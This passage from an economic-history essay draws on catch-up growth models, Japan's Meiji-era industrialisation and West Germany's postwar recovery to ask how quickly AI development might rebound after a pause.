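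Social capability matters because countries rarely fall behind by accident, and whatever held a country back is often still there when it tries to catch up. Abramovitz therefore expected the fastest growth from countries that are "technologically backward but socially advanced". By social capability he meant mainly technical competence and experience in running and financing large firms, but he admitted that nobody knows exactly what it is or how to measure it. Years of schooling are a rough proxy at best. Cichy found no relation between human capital and the speed of technology diffusion among OECD countries, although he thought one might appear if the model accounted for how efficiently countries spend their research money.

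A developer coming out of a pause fits Abramovitz's description unusually well, since it is behind because of a ban rather than some older weakness. But its capability has to survive the pause. In the earlier example of a ten-year pause with λ′ = λ, if teams break up and φ falls from 0.05 to 0.03, growth at release is 2.1 percent instead of 3.6 percent. The rebound almost disappears, even though the backlog is just as large. If φ stays at 0.03, *A* will settle at 60 percent of *T* instead of 71 percent.

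The equations already reflect Abramovitz's argument that catch-up limits itself, because growth slows as *A* approaches *T*. He thought two things could weaken this tendency. Countries learn as they modernise, so their social capability may grow while the gap closes. Their consumers also start to buy the same goods as consumers in the leading country, which makes the leader's techniques easier to use. In the model, both would raise φ over time. But schools and firms that suit today's technology very well may adapt badly to the next one.

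### When technology arrives before skills

Stokey's model treats skills separately from technology. Technology flows into a country faster when there is more left to adopt, when its people are more skilled, and when barriers such as tariffs or poor infrastructure are low. The effect of skill depends on its level relative to the world frontier, so as the frontier advances, the same workforce becomes less able to absorb the newest methods.

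In this model, unlike the simple logistic form, a wide enough gap can therefore trap a country. A wider gap offers more technology to adopt but also makes adoption harder, and beyond a certain point the second effect outweighs the first. Stokey did not calculate how long a halt would have to last to push an economy past that point, but the illustrative parameters allow an estimate. If technology and skills both stood still while the frontier advanced, an economy with no barriers would take about 145 years to reach that point. An economy with barriers so high that its technology normally stays at 59 percent of the frontier would take only about 19.

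Above the trap, technology can catch up fast. In one simulation, Stokey started with a poor country whose technology was at 11 percent of the frontier and removed its barriers. After twenty years its technology had reached 67 percent of the frontier, growing about 11 percent a year on average, compared with 1.9 percent at the frontier. Wages grew only a little over 5 percent a year because skills take decades to build. Relative to the frontier, skills were no higher after twenty years than at the start. Growth in wages and output stayed above 3 percent for another two decades and then faded.

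Removing barriers had a much faster effect than subsidising education. Stokey compared the two policies in economies with the same starting point and the same final level of output. With lower barriers, technology had almost reached its final level relative to the frontier after five years. With the education subsidy, output fell at first because people spent more time learning and less working. It took about two decades to recover its old position relative to the frontier.

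These speeds depend heavily on how close Stokey assumes the most advanced economies come to the world frontier. The main simulations use 94 percent. In a related experiment, raising this to 96 percent added two percentage points to output growth in the first years and four points to wage growth. Lowering it to 91 percent made a growth miracle very hard to produce. The simulations show that removing a barrier can cause a burst of growth, but they are weak evidence of how large the burst would be.

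Stokey also simulated a country that permanently raises its barriers. Output growth drops to 1.1 percent a year and wage growth to 0.6 percent. Both eventually return to 1.9 percent, but output stays about 24 percent below where it would have been. If strict rules remained in place after a pause, developers' progress might likewise return to its normal rate but stay behind where it would have been.

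### Copying and inventing

*Distance to Frontier, Selection, and Economic Growth* (Acemoglu, Aghion and Zilibotti, 2002) argues that the best way to organise an economy depends on its distance from the frontier. All the models so far assume that it is the same at every distance. In the paper's model, firms raise their productivity both by adopting methods from the frontier and by inventing their own, and arrangements that help with adoption can hinder invention.

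Adopting technology takes large investments. Established managers can pay for them out of past profits, while young ones have trouble borrowing. A country that keeps its established managers, even mediocre ones, therefore invests more and adopts faster. Invention depends more on talent, so it benefits when firms replace weak managers with newcomers, even though the newcomers have less money.

Zilibotti (2017), in *Growing and Slowing Down Like China*, gives the central equation. Leaving out random differences between firms, it is

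A(t) = η × frontier(t − 1) + γ × A(t − 1)

Here η measures how well a country imitates, and γ how well it builds on its own knowledge. If *a* is the country's level as a share of the frontier, its growth is η/a + γ − 1. Imitation adds a lot to growth when *a* is small and much less near the frontier.

Take two illustrative arrangements, with a frontier that grows by 2 percent a year. Protecting established firms gives η = 0.02 and γ = 0.99, and open competition gives η = 0.01 and γ = 1.01:

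| Level relative to the frontier | Growth with protected firms | Growth with open competition |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 9% | 6% |
| 50% | 3% | 3% |
| 80% | 1.5% | 2.3% |

Protection works better than competition when a country is below 50 percent of the frontier, and worse above that. A country that never gives up protection stops catching up at two thirds of the frontier, while one that switches at the halfway point closes the gap. Switching too early is also harmful, so Acemoglu, Aghion and Zilibotti think limits on competition can help a backward country for a while. But the firms that profit from protection can bribe politicians to keep it.

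After a universal pause in AI, every developer would be at *a* = 1. The equation then gives the same growth rate after a ten-year pause as after a one-year pause, unless developers had built up knowledge that nobody was yet using.

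## Japan after two centuries of seclusion

In Nelson and Phelps's model, a country grows fastest right after a restriction ends, because that is when it is furthest behind. Japan is the closest thing to a test of this prediction. Its rulers cut it off from most of the world from the 1630s until the 1850s, when American warships forced them to open it. Japan became the first non-Western country to industrialise, but its average income did not start gaining on Britain's until after 1890.

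### What the seclusion policy restricted

The Tokugawa shogunate, the military government that ruled Japan from 1603 to 1868, wanted to keep out foreign influence, including Christianity. Between 1633 and 1639 it banned Japanese people from going abroad and almost all foreigners from coming in. Ōkubo's *Ono Azusa and the Meiji Constitution* describes the limited trade that continued with China and the Netherlands through the port of Nagasaki, and with Korea, the Ryukyu Islands and the Ainu people of the north through regional lords. The Dutch, the only Westerners in the country, lived on a small artificial island in Nagasaki harbour.

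The seclusion policy restricted contact with foreigners, not technology, and Japan kept growing under it. In *How did Japan catch-up with the West?*, Broadberry, Fukao and Settsu (2025) estimate that income per head rose by half between 1721 and 1874. Britain grew faster, so Japanese income per head fell from 67 percent of the British level in 1600 to 33 percent in 1846. Seclusion was probably only one reason Japan fell behind, since Japan was still the fastest-growing economy in Asia and overtook China in the eighteenth century.

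Very little technical knowledge reached Japan through Dutch books. For most of the period, importing books in other Western languages carried the death penalty. *Codification, Technology Absorption, and the Globalization of the Industrial Revolution* (Juhász, Sakabe and Weinstein, 2025) reports that a search of Japanese library catalogues for foreign technical books published before 1870 found only 23 in Dutch. By 1860, Japanese translators had translated eight Western technical books. These counts leave out medicine and pure science, which Japanese scholars of "Dutch learning" studied closely, but they are a fair guide to what someone who wanted to build a factory could read.

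During Japan's seclusion, British inventors developed the steam engine, machines for spinning cotton, and the railway. In 1854 the Americans brought a working locomotive and a telegraph to show the Japanese. Japan agreed to trade with Western countries in 1858, and ten years later a group of nobles overthrew the shogunate in the name of the Emperor Meiji. The new government promised to seek knowledge "throughout the world".

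### A slow economy with fast industries

Broadberry and his co-authors' figures for income per head are in 1990 international dollars, which adjust for differences in prices:

| | 1874 | 1890 | 1909 | 1925 | 1940 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Japan | 1,013 | 1,166 | 1,467 | 2,147 | 3,071 |
| As a percentage of the United Kingdom | 29.9 | 29.1 | 32.5 | 41.7 | 44.8 |
| As a percentage of the United States | 41.4 | 34.4 | 29.2 | 34.2 | 43.8 |

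Japan's income grew by 0.9 percent a year from 1874 to 1890, 1.2 percent from 1890 to 1909, and 2.4 percent from 1909 to 1940. Nelson and Phelps's model, with a constant φ, predicts that growth would slow over these periods instead. If the model applies to Japan at all, φ must have been very low when the country opened and then risen for decades.

The catch-up looks faster when measured in years. Japan's income in 1874 was about the same as Britain's in 1650, and its income in 1940 was a little below Britain's in 1874. Japan covered roughly two centuries of British progress in 66 years, about three times Britain's historical pace. As with Russia, this figure makes the catch-up look more impressive because Britain's early growth was slow. In 1940 Japan was still about 70 years behind Britain, and its income relative to the United States had only returned to its 1870s level.

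Some parts of the economy moved much faster. This table shows Japanese output per worker as a percentage of the British level:

| | 1891 | 1911 | 1920 | 1935 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole economy | 18.5 | 23.8 | 31.0 | 33.4 |
| Mining and manufacturing | 10.7 | 20.8 | 30.9 | 41.5 |
| Transport, communications and utilities | 7.3 | 36.1 | 48.0 | 78.1 |
| Farming, forestry and fishing | 34.9 | 44.3 | 58.0 | 35.9 |

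Between 1891 and 1920, output per worker in mining and manufacturing grew by 4 percent a year in Japan and 0.4 percent in Britain. Output per worker across Japan's whole economy grew more slowly because 62 percent of its workers were in farming in 1890, and 53 percent still were in 1920. More than half of this economy-wide growth came from giving each worker more capital. The rest came from total factor productivity, which grew by 1.1 percent a year, about three times the British rate.

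### How Japan learned to spin cotton

Cotton spinning was Japan's first internationally competitive modern industry, but it began with more than a decade of failure. The Satsuma domain opened the country's first mechanised mill in 1867, with machinery from the British firm Platt Brothers. From 1878 the Meiji government built model mills and sold subsidised British machines to private owners. In *Knowledge Diffusion and Industry Growth*, Braguinsky (2015) used monthly records from every mill to find out why these efforts achieved so little.

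The government's technical adviser, Masatatsu Ishikawa, had no training in cotton spinning and could not read English. He once waited a year for a document on spinning to be translated. He favoured water power, which left mills short of power in some seasons, and recommended machines built for American cotton, which has longer fibres than Japanese cotton. Between 1883 and 1886, the mills that he or his associates guided were about 16 percent less productive than other government-aided mills, after accounting for differences in labour and machines.

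The banker Eiichi Shibusawa founded the Osaka Spinning Company with private money. He recruited Takeo Yamanobe, who was studying the economics of insurance in London. Yamanobe switched to mechanical engineering and then worked shifts in a Lancashire mill. Platt Brothers adapted its machines to Japanese cotton for him, and one of its experienced engineers came to Osaka to guide the installation. The mill opened in 1883 with steam power and about five times as many spindles as a typical government-sponsored mill. By 1886 it was producing 46 percent of the industry's yarn.

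The government withdrew its support for the industry that year, and private firms quickly entered it. From about 1887 nearly all new mills bought ring spinning machines, a newer design than the mules used before, and ring spinning spread faster in Japan than anywhere else. Domestic yarn output overtook imports in 1890.

By 1910, according to estimates that Juhász and colleagues cite, Japanese textile mills produced 96 percent as much per unit of capital as British ones. Japan had started in 1867, 96 years after Richard Arkwright opened his first water-powered cotton mill in England. It caught up on this measure in 43 years, compared with the 139 years Britain had taken, so it moved about 3.2 times as fast. It did not catch up in output per worker, because successful Japanese mills employed many low-paid workers per machine. The industry was also still fairly small. A 1916 newspaper report,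 *Japan's Cotton Industry*, puts Japan's spindles at about a third of Russia's number.

Earlier historians gave much of the credit to the spinners' trade association, which shared technical information among its members. But the association already existed during the years of failure, when it spread Ishikawa's advice. Braguinsky and Hounshell (2014) argue in *Spinning Tales About Japanese Cotton Spinning* that competition mattered more than those historians thought, because weak firms failed and better ones took over their machines and workers.

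Trained engineers also made a difference. In 1893, mills that drew on college-educated engineers were more productive and more profitable than other mills, and Indian and American cotton made up more than twice as large a share of the cotton they used. By 1898 the productivity gap had disappeared. Even with open sharing of information, good practice took about ten years to spread through a single industry.

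### Teachers, schools and new words

Japan's cotton spinning industry benefited from government education, although Braguinsky presents its success as a victory for private initiative. Most of the industry's engineers had studied at the Imperial College of Engineering, which the government founded in 1871 under the young Scottish engineer Henry Dyer. Teaching was in English, and students spent long periods working in mines and companies.

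The college was part of a much larger programme. The Meiji government hired about 2,400 foreigners as instructors and advisers, who provided some 9,500 person-years of work. The Iwakura Mission, which left in 1871, took about a hundred officials and students overseas for two years to learn how Western countries and their industries worked. The government made elementary school compulsory in 1872, although many parents resisted at first. Enrolment rose from 40 percent in 1874 to 91 percent in 1890 among boys, and from 15 to 72 percent among girls. A land tax introduced in 1873 helped pay for the programme. By 1884 Japan was raising about eight times as much tax per person as China.

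Foreign teachers and work abroad could pass on tacit knowledge, which is know-how learned mainly through practice. *Codified knowledge* is know-how written down so that a trained reader can use it without the writer's help, such as a manual for laying out a spinning mill and maintaining its machines. A printer can produce thousands of copies of a manual, whereas one teacher can train only a few people at a time. But people have to be able to read the manual, and in 1870 about 84 percent of the world's technical books were in English, French, German or Italian.

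Translating Western books into Japanese was hard because the language had no words for much of what they described. A translator could spell out "telegraph" in Japanese sounds, but readers would not know what it meant. Translators also had to choose the same new words, or readers would not know that two books were about the same thing.

The shogunate began work on both problems soon after the American ships first arrived in 1853. It set up an Institute of Barbarian Books, whose translators built new terms from Chinese characters that educated Japanese readers already knew. For example, "telegraph" became *denshin*, "electric message". The institute published an English–Japanese dictionary in 1862, and a much larger one with many technical terms followed in 1871. Japanese gained about 100 new words a year before the 1860s and more than 1,000 a year after the second dictionary.

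Juhász and colleagues found that 74 percent of the people they could identify who had translated a technical book between 1870 and 1885 were government employees. Private publishers had little reason to pay for translations that competitors could paraphrase. The number of technical books in Japan's national library rose from 706 in 1880 to 2,823 in 1890, which was more than any European language except English and French had in 1870.

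### Did the books make industries grow?

Juhász and colleagues tested whether this reading material helped industry. If it did, the industries with the most to learn from the Industrial Revolution should have grown fastest, and only in countries where people could read about it.

To measure how much each industry had to learn, they compared 460 English-language books on industrial techniques, mostly from the mid-nineteenth century, with summaries of British patents from 1780 to 1852. They turned each text into a list of numbers that recorded how often it used each word or pair of words, with less weight on words common to many texts. If P is the list for the patents and M is the list for an industry's manuals, the industry's score is

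patent relevance = (P · M) / (|P| |M|)

This score is the cosine of the angle between the two lists. It equals 1 if both texts use the same words in the same proportions, and 0 if they have no words in common. Textile yarn scored highest, at 0.146, followed by clothing accessories and woven cotton. Lead, spices and firewood scored lowest, at about 0.007. The scores do not depend on which books Japanese translators chose, which matters because the translators may have favoured industries that were already doing well.

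The researchers then combined trade records into a dataset of 93 industries in 37 countries and colonies, and compared each industry's patent relevance with its export growth from the early 1880s to the late 1900s. In Japan, an industry whose patent relevance was one standard deviation higher had export growth 12 percentage points a year faster and productivity growth 1.2 points a year faster.

Outside Japan, in countries that did not speak one of the four main technical languages, the same difference in relevance went with export growth about 7 points a year lower. In countries that did, the study's coefficients add up to a difference of about 0.8 points in favour of the more relevant industries. Speaking one of these languages therefore seems to have stopped a country from losing ground in those industries, but only Japan gained a lot. The researchers suggest that Japan had more to learn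 because it started later.

From 1875 to 1880, Japan's exports grew more slowly in the industries with the most to learn, as in the rest of Asia. This pattern reversed around 1890, and by 1895 exports were clearly growing faster in those industries. The result for the whole period holds when the researchers use American patents, control for each industry's use of steam power, or leave out textiles.

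This is good evidence that Japan started to benefit from Western industrial technology around 1890, but weaker evidence that books were the reason. Patent relevance explains only about 11 percent of the variation in export growth among Japanese industries. The productivity figures are inferred from trade data, so they are not an independent check. Exports also depended on wages. Broadberry and colleagues estimate that Japanese industrial labour cost about a third less per unit of output than British labour in 1901, which may have given labour-intensive industries such as textiles an extra advantage.

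### Rival explanations

Japan already had widespread literacy and active markets before 1853, and new income estimates suggest it was richer than historians used to think. Broadberry and colleagues put its income in 1870 above that of Greece, Portugal and Russia. These advantages help explain why Japan could use foreign technology when other countries could not. But they had built up gradually, so they do not explain why exports changed so suddenly in the 1880s.

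Free trade does not fit the timing of Japan's industrialization either. In 1883, 25 years after Japan agreed to trade with the West, about 80 percent of its exports were still primary products such as raw materials. The share of manufactured goods then tripled in 13 years. Open trade at first wiped out much of the traditional cotton-spinning industry, though later mills depended on foreign machines and Indian cotton.

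The new government's reforms are a more serious rival explanation. Juhász and colleagues point out that the government had carried out most of its important reforms by 1875, well before manufactured exports took off. But some reforms take time to work. A child who started school in 1872 would have reached working age in the 1880s, and the Imperial College of Engineering produced its first graduates in 1879. Either could explain a change around 1890 as easily as the books could. Publishers may also have printed more manuals to meet demand from new factories.

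These explanations are hard to separate in Ishikawa's case. Juhász and colleagues use his year-long wait for a translation to show how much the lack of Japanese books held industry back, while Braguinsky uses it to show how unqualified Ishikawa was. Both are probably right. Ishikawa needed a book he could read, but the later success of British-trained engineers suggests that a book alone would not have been enough. By 1893 every mill could buy technical books in Japanese, and mills without a trained engineer still did worse.

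Juhász and colleagues describe codified knowledge, such as technical books, as necessary but not sufficient. They point out that China had published over 30,000 technical books by the early 1960s without sustained fast growth.

### The length of the preparation

Japan began catching up with Britain in income per head 32 years after it opened to trade in 1858, and 22 years after the fall of the shogunate. Manufactured exports took off sooner, about 12 years after the second dictionary. In cotton spinning, the first clear success came 16 years after the first mill, and domestic output overtook imports only seven years later. Most of the delay came before anyone had a working combination of machines, materials and trained people.

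Seclusion had kept Japanese people from using new technology or learning how to use it, so they had to build those skills after it ended. AI researchers would keep most of their skills through a five-year pause and could probably restart much sooner than Japan did, unless the pause also stopped them from writing down what they knew.

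## Recovery after war in West Germany and elsewhere

West Germany already had industrial skills in 1945, whereas Japan had to build them after its isolation ended. West Germany had been part of one of the world's strongest industrial economies until output collapsed in the last year of the Second World War. It then recovered so quickly that living standards doubled in the 1950s. Its recovery after the collapse is probably the closest historical parallel to progress that stops and later resumes.

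Between 1950 and 1960, West German gross domestic product (GDP) grew by nearly 8 percent a year, faster than in any other European economy. Germans call this the *Wirtschaftswunder*, or economic miracle. Economists have argued since the 1960s about whether the country was returning to its earlier growth path or copying American methods, and both sides are partly right. A return to the earlier path would make the growth evidence about what follows an interruption, while copying would make it another case of a latecomer learning from a leader.

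### Jánossy's trend line

The Hungarian economist Ferenc Jánossy gave the best-known version of the first view in *The End of the Economic Miracle*, which appeared in English in 1969. He argued that an economy's long-run potential output depends on the number and skills of its workers. A war can wreck machines and leave factories idle, so output falls far below this potential. But most workers keep their skills and young people go on learning, so the potential keeps rising along its old trend.

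After a war, repairing machines puts skilled people back to work, so returns on investment are much higher than usual. Output grows fast until it reaches the old trend, a phase economists call *reconstruction growth*. Growth then slows to the rate at which the workforce and its skills improve, even if firms keep investing heavily.

Suppose an economy normally grows by 3 percent a year, and a war leaves its output at 60 percent of the trend, or about 17 years behind. To regain the trend in ten years, it must grow by about 8.4 percent a year, 2.8 times its normal rate, before dropping back to 3 percent. The full rebound in the earlier calculation from Nelson and Phelps's model follows a similar pattern, with growing knowledge in place of growing skills.

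Reconstruction and catch-up both make a country grow fast and then slow down. Catch-up growth slows as the country nears the leader's level, whereas reconstruction growth slows once the country returns to its own prewar trend, even if the leader is still far ahead. Reconstruction growth should therefore depend on how much output the country lost, and catch-up growth on how far behind the leader it is.

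### Why output collapsed when the factories survived

In 1948, GDP in the area that became West Germany was 64 percent of its 1938 level, while Britain's was 13 percent higher than before the war. Most studies compare only 1938 and 1948, but *Understanding West German Economic Growth in the 1950s* (Eichengreen and Ritschl, 2008) also estimates output in the years between. It estimates that the German economy kept growing until 1944 and that output then fell by about two thirds in a single year.

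Most of the factories survived. In mid-1944 Allied bombers began to concentrate on electric power, synthetic fuel and railways, which the rest of the economy depended on. Mines could no longer get enough coal to power stations and factories, and the resulting energy crisis lasted into 1947. Eichengreen and Ritschl's figures for West Germany, where 1936 is 100, show how little the fall in output had to do with a loss of equipment:

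| | 1944 | 1946 | 1948 | 1950 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Industrial capacity | 136 | 116 | 113 | 122 |
| Coal output | 106 | 46 | 75 | 96 |

West Germany's population also rose, from 42 million in 1939 to almost 50 million in 1950, as soldiers came home and refugees arrived from the east. The country had more people and more industrial capacity than in 1936, but it produced much less than before the war.

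The fall in German output appears mostly as a fall in total factor productivity. Between 1944 and 1946, output per head fell by about 72 percent and capital per head by 31 percent. If capital has its usual weight of one third, the loss of capital accounts for a fall in output of only about 12 percent. The rest is a 69 percent fall in total factor productivity, compared with a 12 percent fall in Britain. German engineers still had their technical knowledge, but total factor productivity also falls when machines stand idle for lack of coal.

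West Germany was short of city housing as well as coal. According to a column on the economics website VoxEU, bombing had destroyed so much of it that millions of people were stuck in the countryside, where they could not find work, while factories in the cities lacked workers. Price controls lasted until the currency reform of 1948, and Allied restrictions on some strategic industries lasted longer. As these obstacles disappeared, total factor productivity grew by 15 to 20 percent a year between 1946 and 1950, compared with about 2 percent a year in Britain.

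These figures fit the pattern Jánossy described, but not his explanation. He thought war leaves a country with too few machines for its skilled workers. West German industry had plenty of machines but lacked coal, transport and workers who could live near the factories. This probably made the first years of recovery faster, because reopening one railway line can restart many existing factories, while replacing those factories would take years.

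The West German case also shows that a large stock of equipment does not guarantee a quick restart. West German industry had 13 percent more capacity in 1948 than in 1936, but the economy was still producing far less than before the war. AI developers with many unused chips could have the same problem if they did not have enough electricity to run them.

### Capital, farms and the size of the loss

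Standard growth theory offers another explanation for the 1950s. A country with little capital per worker earns high returns on investment, so it invests a lot and grows fast until it has a normal amount of capital. Eichengreen and Ritschl tested this explanation by comparing West Germany with Britain. The table shows growth in percent a year:

| | West Germany 1950–60 | Britain 1950–60 | West Germany 1960–73 | Britain 1960–73 |
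|---|---|---|---|---|
| Output | 8.0 | 2.9 | 3.5 | 3.2 |
| Output per unit of labour | 6.9 | 2.3 | 4.3 | 3.9 |
| Capital per unit of labour | 4.6 | 3.4 | 7.3 | 6.0 |
| Total factor productivity | 5.4 | 1.2 | 1.8 | 1.9 |

If more capital alone had caused the growth, capital per worker would have risen about three times as fast as output per worker. In West Germany, it rose more slowly than output per worker. Even if capital is given twice its usual weight, it explains less than half of the growth in output per worker.

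After 1960, West German firms added capital per worker faster than before, but productivity growth fell to the British rate. Jánossy's theory predicts this slowdown, because investment stops producing unusually fast growth once the economy is back on its trend. Eichengreen and Ritschl note that other estimates of German productivity growth in the 1960s are higher than theirs, so the slowdown may have been less sharp than the table suggests.

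A third explanation is that workers left unproductive farms for factories. Agriculture's share of West German employment fell from 22 percent in 1950 to 13 percent in 1960. To estimate the largest possible effect, Eichengreen and Ritschl assumed that the workers who left had been producing nothing. The share of workers outside farming grew by 1.1 percent a year. With a weight of two thirds for labour, this adds about 0.7 percentage points to annual growth, a small part of the 8 percent.

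The economic historian Peter Temin had reached a different conclusion in 2002 by comparing 15 Western European countries. In his model, a country's growth depends on its income in 1950, its share of workers in farming and its change in output between 1938 and 1948. Countries with a larger share of workers in farming grew faster, while the change in output had no statistically significant effect.

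Eichengreen and Ritschl ran the same test on the same data and found that the war loss did matter in the 1950s. But West Germany still grew about 1.1 percentage points a year faster than the model predicted, and when they allowed for this, the effect of the war loss was no longer significant. They then measured the loss from 1941 to 1946 instead, because Germany was roughly on its long-term path in 1941 and had hardly begun to recover in 1946. This raised the share of the differences in growth between countries that the model explained from 61 to 78 percent. West Germany's unexplained growth fell to about 0.6 points a year, and to about 0.2 when they measured growth another way.

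This is decent evidence for reconstruction, but 15 countries are very few for a model with three explanatory variables, and the result depends on the choice of dates. Eichengreen and Ritschl report that 1944 would have fitted even better than 1941, but they had a good reason for choosing 1941. Long hours and forced labour had raised output in 1944 to a level that Germany could not have kept up in peacetime.

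### How much was catch-up with the United States?

Growth accounting cannot separate recovery from borrowed technology. A firm that copies an American assembly line raises its total factor productivity, and so does a firm whose coal deliveries start again. Eichengreen and Ritschl's figures rule out capital as the main cause of the miracle, but the productivity growth of 5.4 percent a year could therefore include a lot of copying.

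Their comparison with Britain suggests that West Germany did more than regain its pre-war position. German output per hour was 72 percent of the British level in 1913 and 76 percent in 1938. It was 62 percent in 1950, 96 percent in 1960 and 109 percent in 1973. Returning to about 76 percent accounts for roughly half of what West Germany gained on Britain in the 1950s, and the rest took it to a position it had never held before.

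Eichengreen and Ritschl would reply that 1938 is the wrong benchmark. Germany was growing faster than Britain before 1914, but war, inflation and depression then held it back. If the German trend of 1900–1913 is extended, it overtakes the extended British trend by the mid-1930s. West German output per head returned to this extended German trend after the war, so on this view even the second half of the gain was recovery.

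How much of the miracle counts as reconstruction depends on what we take the old path to be. It could be the level Germany had reached before the war, or a line drawn through 13 years of data and extended for almost fifty more. The second choice assumes that Germany would have kept up its pre-1914 pace until 1960 without the wars, which nobody can check. People who say that AI would "return to trend" after a pause face the same problem, because they must choose which years to draw the trend through and how far to extend it.

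Studies of more countries usually find that both causes mattered. Rolf Dumke's *Reassessing the Wirtschaftswunder* (1990) compared 16 rich countries from 1950 to 1980 and found that reconstruction and the technology gap each contributed substantially to growth. Tamás Vonyó's *Post-war reconstruction and the Golden Age of economic growth* (2008) followed countries over time instead of comparing them once. It found that reconstruction explained most of the fast growth of the 1950s and 1960s in the core industrial countries, and that growth slowed once reconstruction was complete. In poorer, peripheral countries, rapid catch-up from the late 1950s came mainly from modernising the structure of the economy.

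Later work by Petros Milionis and Vonyó makes reconstruction look even more important. According to their abstract, quoted in Marginal Revolution's *How much did World War II boost post-war growth?*, reconstruction raised growth around the world until the mid-1970s. Without it, global growth between 1950 and 1975 would have been about 40 percent lower, and only slightly higher than in the following 25 years.

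If this is right, the effects of the war were still raising growth thirty years after it ended in 1945, so reconstruction can add a lot of growth but take decades to do so. Eichengreen and Ritschl also found that war losses affected growth after 1960, although the effect weakened over time.

### Why Abramovitz's correlation fits both views

Abramovitz's data on 16 countries show why recovery from the war is hard to separate from the adoption of American methods. Between 1938 and 1950, the average productivity gap with the United States widened by 39 percent, and poorer countries lost more ground than richer ones. A country with low productivity in 1950 was therefore likely to have both large war losses to recover and a long-standing backlog of American methods to adopt.

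Countries with lower productivity in 1950 tended to grow faster up to 1979 (rank correlation −0.92). Reconstruction and catch-up would both predict this, so the correlation does not show whether the least productive countries were repairing damage or learning something new. It was almost as strong in 1960–73 (−0.90), when most war damage was long gone. This points towards catch-up, unless reconstruction lasted as long as Milionis and Vonyó think.

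Abramovitz himself warned that this sample of successful industrialisers was biased, and thought a wider group of countries was unlikely to show the same convergence. Errors in the data could also strengthen the correlation. If the data understate a country's initial productivity, the country looks poorer than it was and its later growth looks faster.

In his view, catch-up was exceptionally strong after 1945 because large technology gaps and greater social capability coincided with freer trade, a supply of workers from farms and abroad, and government support for investment. Before the war, at least one of these had usually been missing.

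### Did defeat clear the way?

The economist Mancur Olson argued that defeat helped Germany by destroying the cartels, unions and lobbies that had protected old ways of doing business. Abramovitz largely agreed, and thought that postwar reform had weakened monopolies and brought new people into positions of power. If this explains West Germany's rapid postwar growth, the growth came from these changes rather than from a return to the prewar growth path, and an interruption without similar changes would not produce the same growth.

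Eichengreen and Ritschl think much less changed than Olson supposed. The Allies split up the big Berlin banks, but the regional successors of Deutsche Bank kept a joint board that secretly coordinated their strategies, and the banks merged again after West Germany regained its sovereignty in 1955. Resistance from heavy industry delayed an antitrust law until 1957, and the law exempted many of the sectors the government had regulated since the 1930s. The unions came back with the same structure as in the 1920s and often the same leaders. Even Ludwig Erhard, the minister who became famous for freeing the economy in 1948, kept the prices of coal, electricity and rail travel below cost.

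On this account, continuity helped the recovery. Firms, trade associations and training schemes from before the war still existed, so people could resume working together in familiar ways. One important change was that the currency reform of 1948 wiped out most of the German government's debts. As a result, public debt in 1950 was about 20 percent of national income in West Germany, compared with 194 percent in Britain. Low interest payments let the German government keep taxes low.

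Germany's experience after the First World War is strong evidence that surviving skills are not enough for a rebound. Germany also had skilled workers and modern industry in 1919, but its output per head stayed below the pre-1914 trend throughout the period between the wars. It came close only during the war boom of the early 1940s. If countries automatically returned to their trend after a shock, Germany should have done so in the 1920s.

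Abramovitz blames the weak recovery of Europe in the 1920s on financial disorder, new borders and protectionism. After 1945 the United States worked to prevent a repeat. The VoxEU column argues that the Marshall Plan, the American aid programme that began in 1948, mattered more for its conditions than for its money. Governments that took the aid had to open up trade and lift wartime controls. A country can return to its old trend faster if its neighbours want it to, and the plan also compensated France and other countries with claims on German reparations so that they would accept a German recovery.

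### Lost ground and new ground

Much of the economic miracle was a return to levels of output that Germany had reached before. In 1950, output per head was still 30 to 40 percent below its 1941 level. It then grew by about 7 percent a year, so it would have passed that level between 1955 and 1958. The fastest growth, the 15 to 20 percent a year of the late 1940s, came entirely from recovering lost output.

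Unlike a war, an AI pause would leave developers with their old models, so they would have nothing to rebuild and all their growth would have to come from new progress.

West Germany's recovery resembles a technology advancing after a pause only from the point where it passed its earlier peak. Productivity growth had fallen to the British rate by the 1960s, so the unusually fast growth beyond that peak probably lasted only a few years. German firms also had help from abroad. Germany had missed more than a decade of normal progress, but its firms could copy what American firms had learned in that time.

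In 1950, West Germany was about 21 years behind Britain in output per hour, measured at Britain's growth rate in the 1950s. By 1960 it was about two years behind, having grown three times as fast as Britain over the decade. This was one of the fastest catch-ups of any large economy up to that time, but it still took ten years, starting after the worst of the disruption was over.

### How often economies recover

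West Germany's recovery is famous because it was so unusual, which makes it a poor guide to what normally follows a war. *The Economics of War and Peace* (2022), from the European Bank for Reconstruction and Development (EBRD), covers a much larger set of wars from the past two centuries, all of which reduced income per head by at least 5 percent. It compares each country with a weighted average of similar countries that stayed at peace, and counts the country as recovered when its income reaches the level predicted from that comparison group.

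Countries recovered within five years in 29 percent of cases and within ten years in about a third. In almost half, they were still below the predicted level after 25 years. Even Japan, also celebrated for its recovery after 1945, needed 15 years. Iran never got back to the level of its comparison group after its war with Iraq in the 1980s.

This is a stricter test than regaining the pre-war level of output, which most war-damaged economies did within five years of 1945, according to VoxEU. A country can regain its old level and still be permanently poorer than it would have been without the war. The stricter test is the relevant one for a technology, because the overhang worry is that the technology will make up the progress it missed during a pause.

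Recent work on smaller conflicts is just as discouraging. In the April 2026 *World Economic Outlook* of the International Monetary Fund (IMF), Balima, Ladreit and colleagues (2026) studied conflicts since 1946 that were serious enough to affect a whole economy. On average, output fell by about 3 percent when fighting began and by about 7 percent within five years. The losses were still visible after a decade and were usually larger than those after banking crises, currency crises, government defaults or severe natural disasters.

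These losses are broadly in line with earlier estimates, including those of Federle and colleagues (2026), who used 150 years of data on 60 countries. Economists disagree more about how wars compare with other economic disasters. Cerra and Saxena (2008) found that countries recover better from civil wars than from banking and currency crises, but Mueller (2012) argued that measurement problems produced this result and that civil wars do far more damage.

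A working paper that followed in September, *Macroeconomics of War and Recovery* (Balima, Ladreit and colleagues, 2026), examined what happened after 158 conflicts ended. It found little sign of the investment boom that standard theory predicts because countries that have lost capital should earn high returns on new capital. When peace lasted, output recovered gradually and regained only a modest part of what had been lost in the war. This recovery came mostly from employment, while capital and productivity stayed weak. West Germany's recovery, by contrast, came mostly from productivity.

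Data on individual firms suggest a reason. Firms that survived a conflict hired more people, but many could not borrow enough to replace lost equipment. Exporters, firms in capital-intensive industries and firms with healthy finances did better.

### What separates a rebound from a permanent loss

The EBRD's economists compared countries that recovered within ten years with those that did not. The countries that recovered had grown faster and had better democratic institutions before the war. Their wars were shorter, less damaging and less likely to be civil wars, and fighting was less likely to start again. Each extra percentage point of growth before the war made a recovery about 6 percent more likely. Foreign aid explained only about 10 percent of the differences in how long recovery took.

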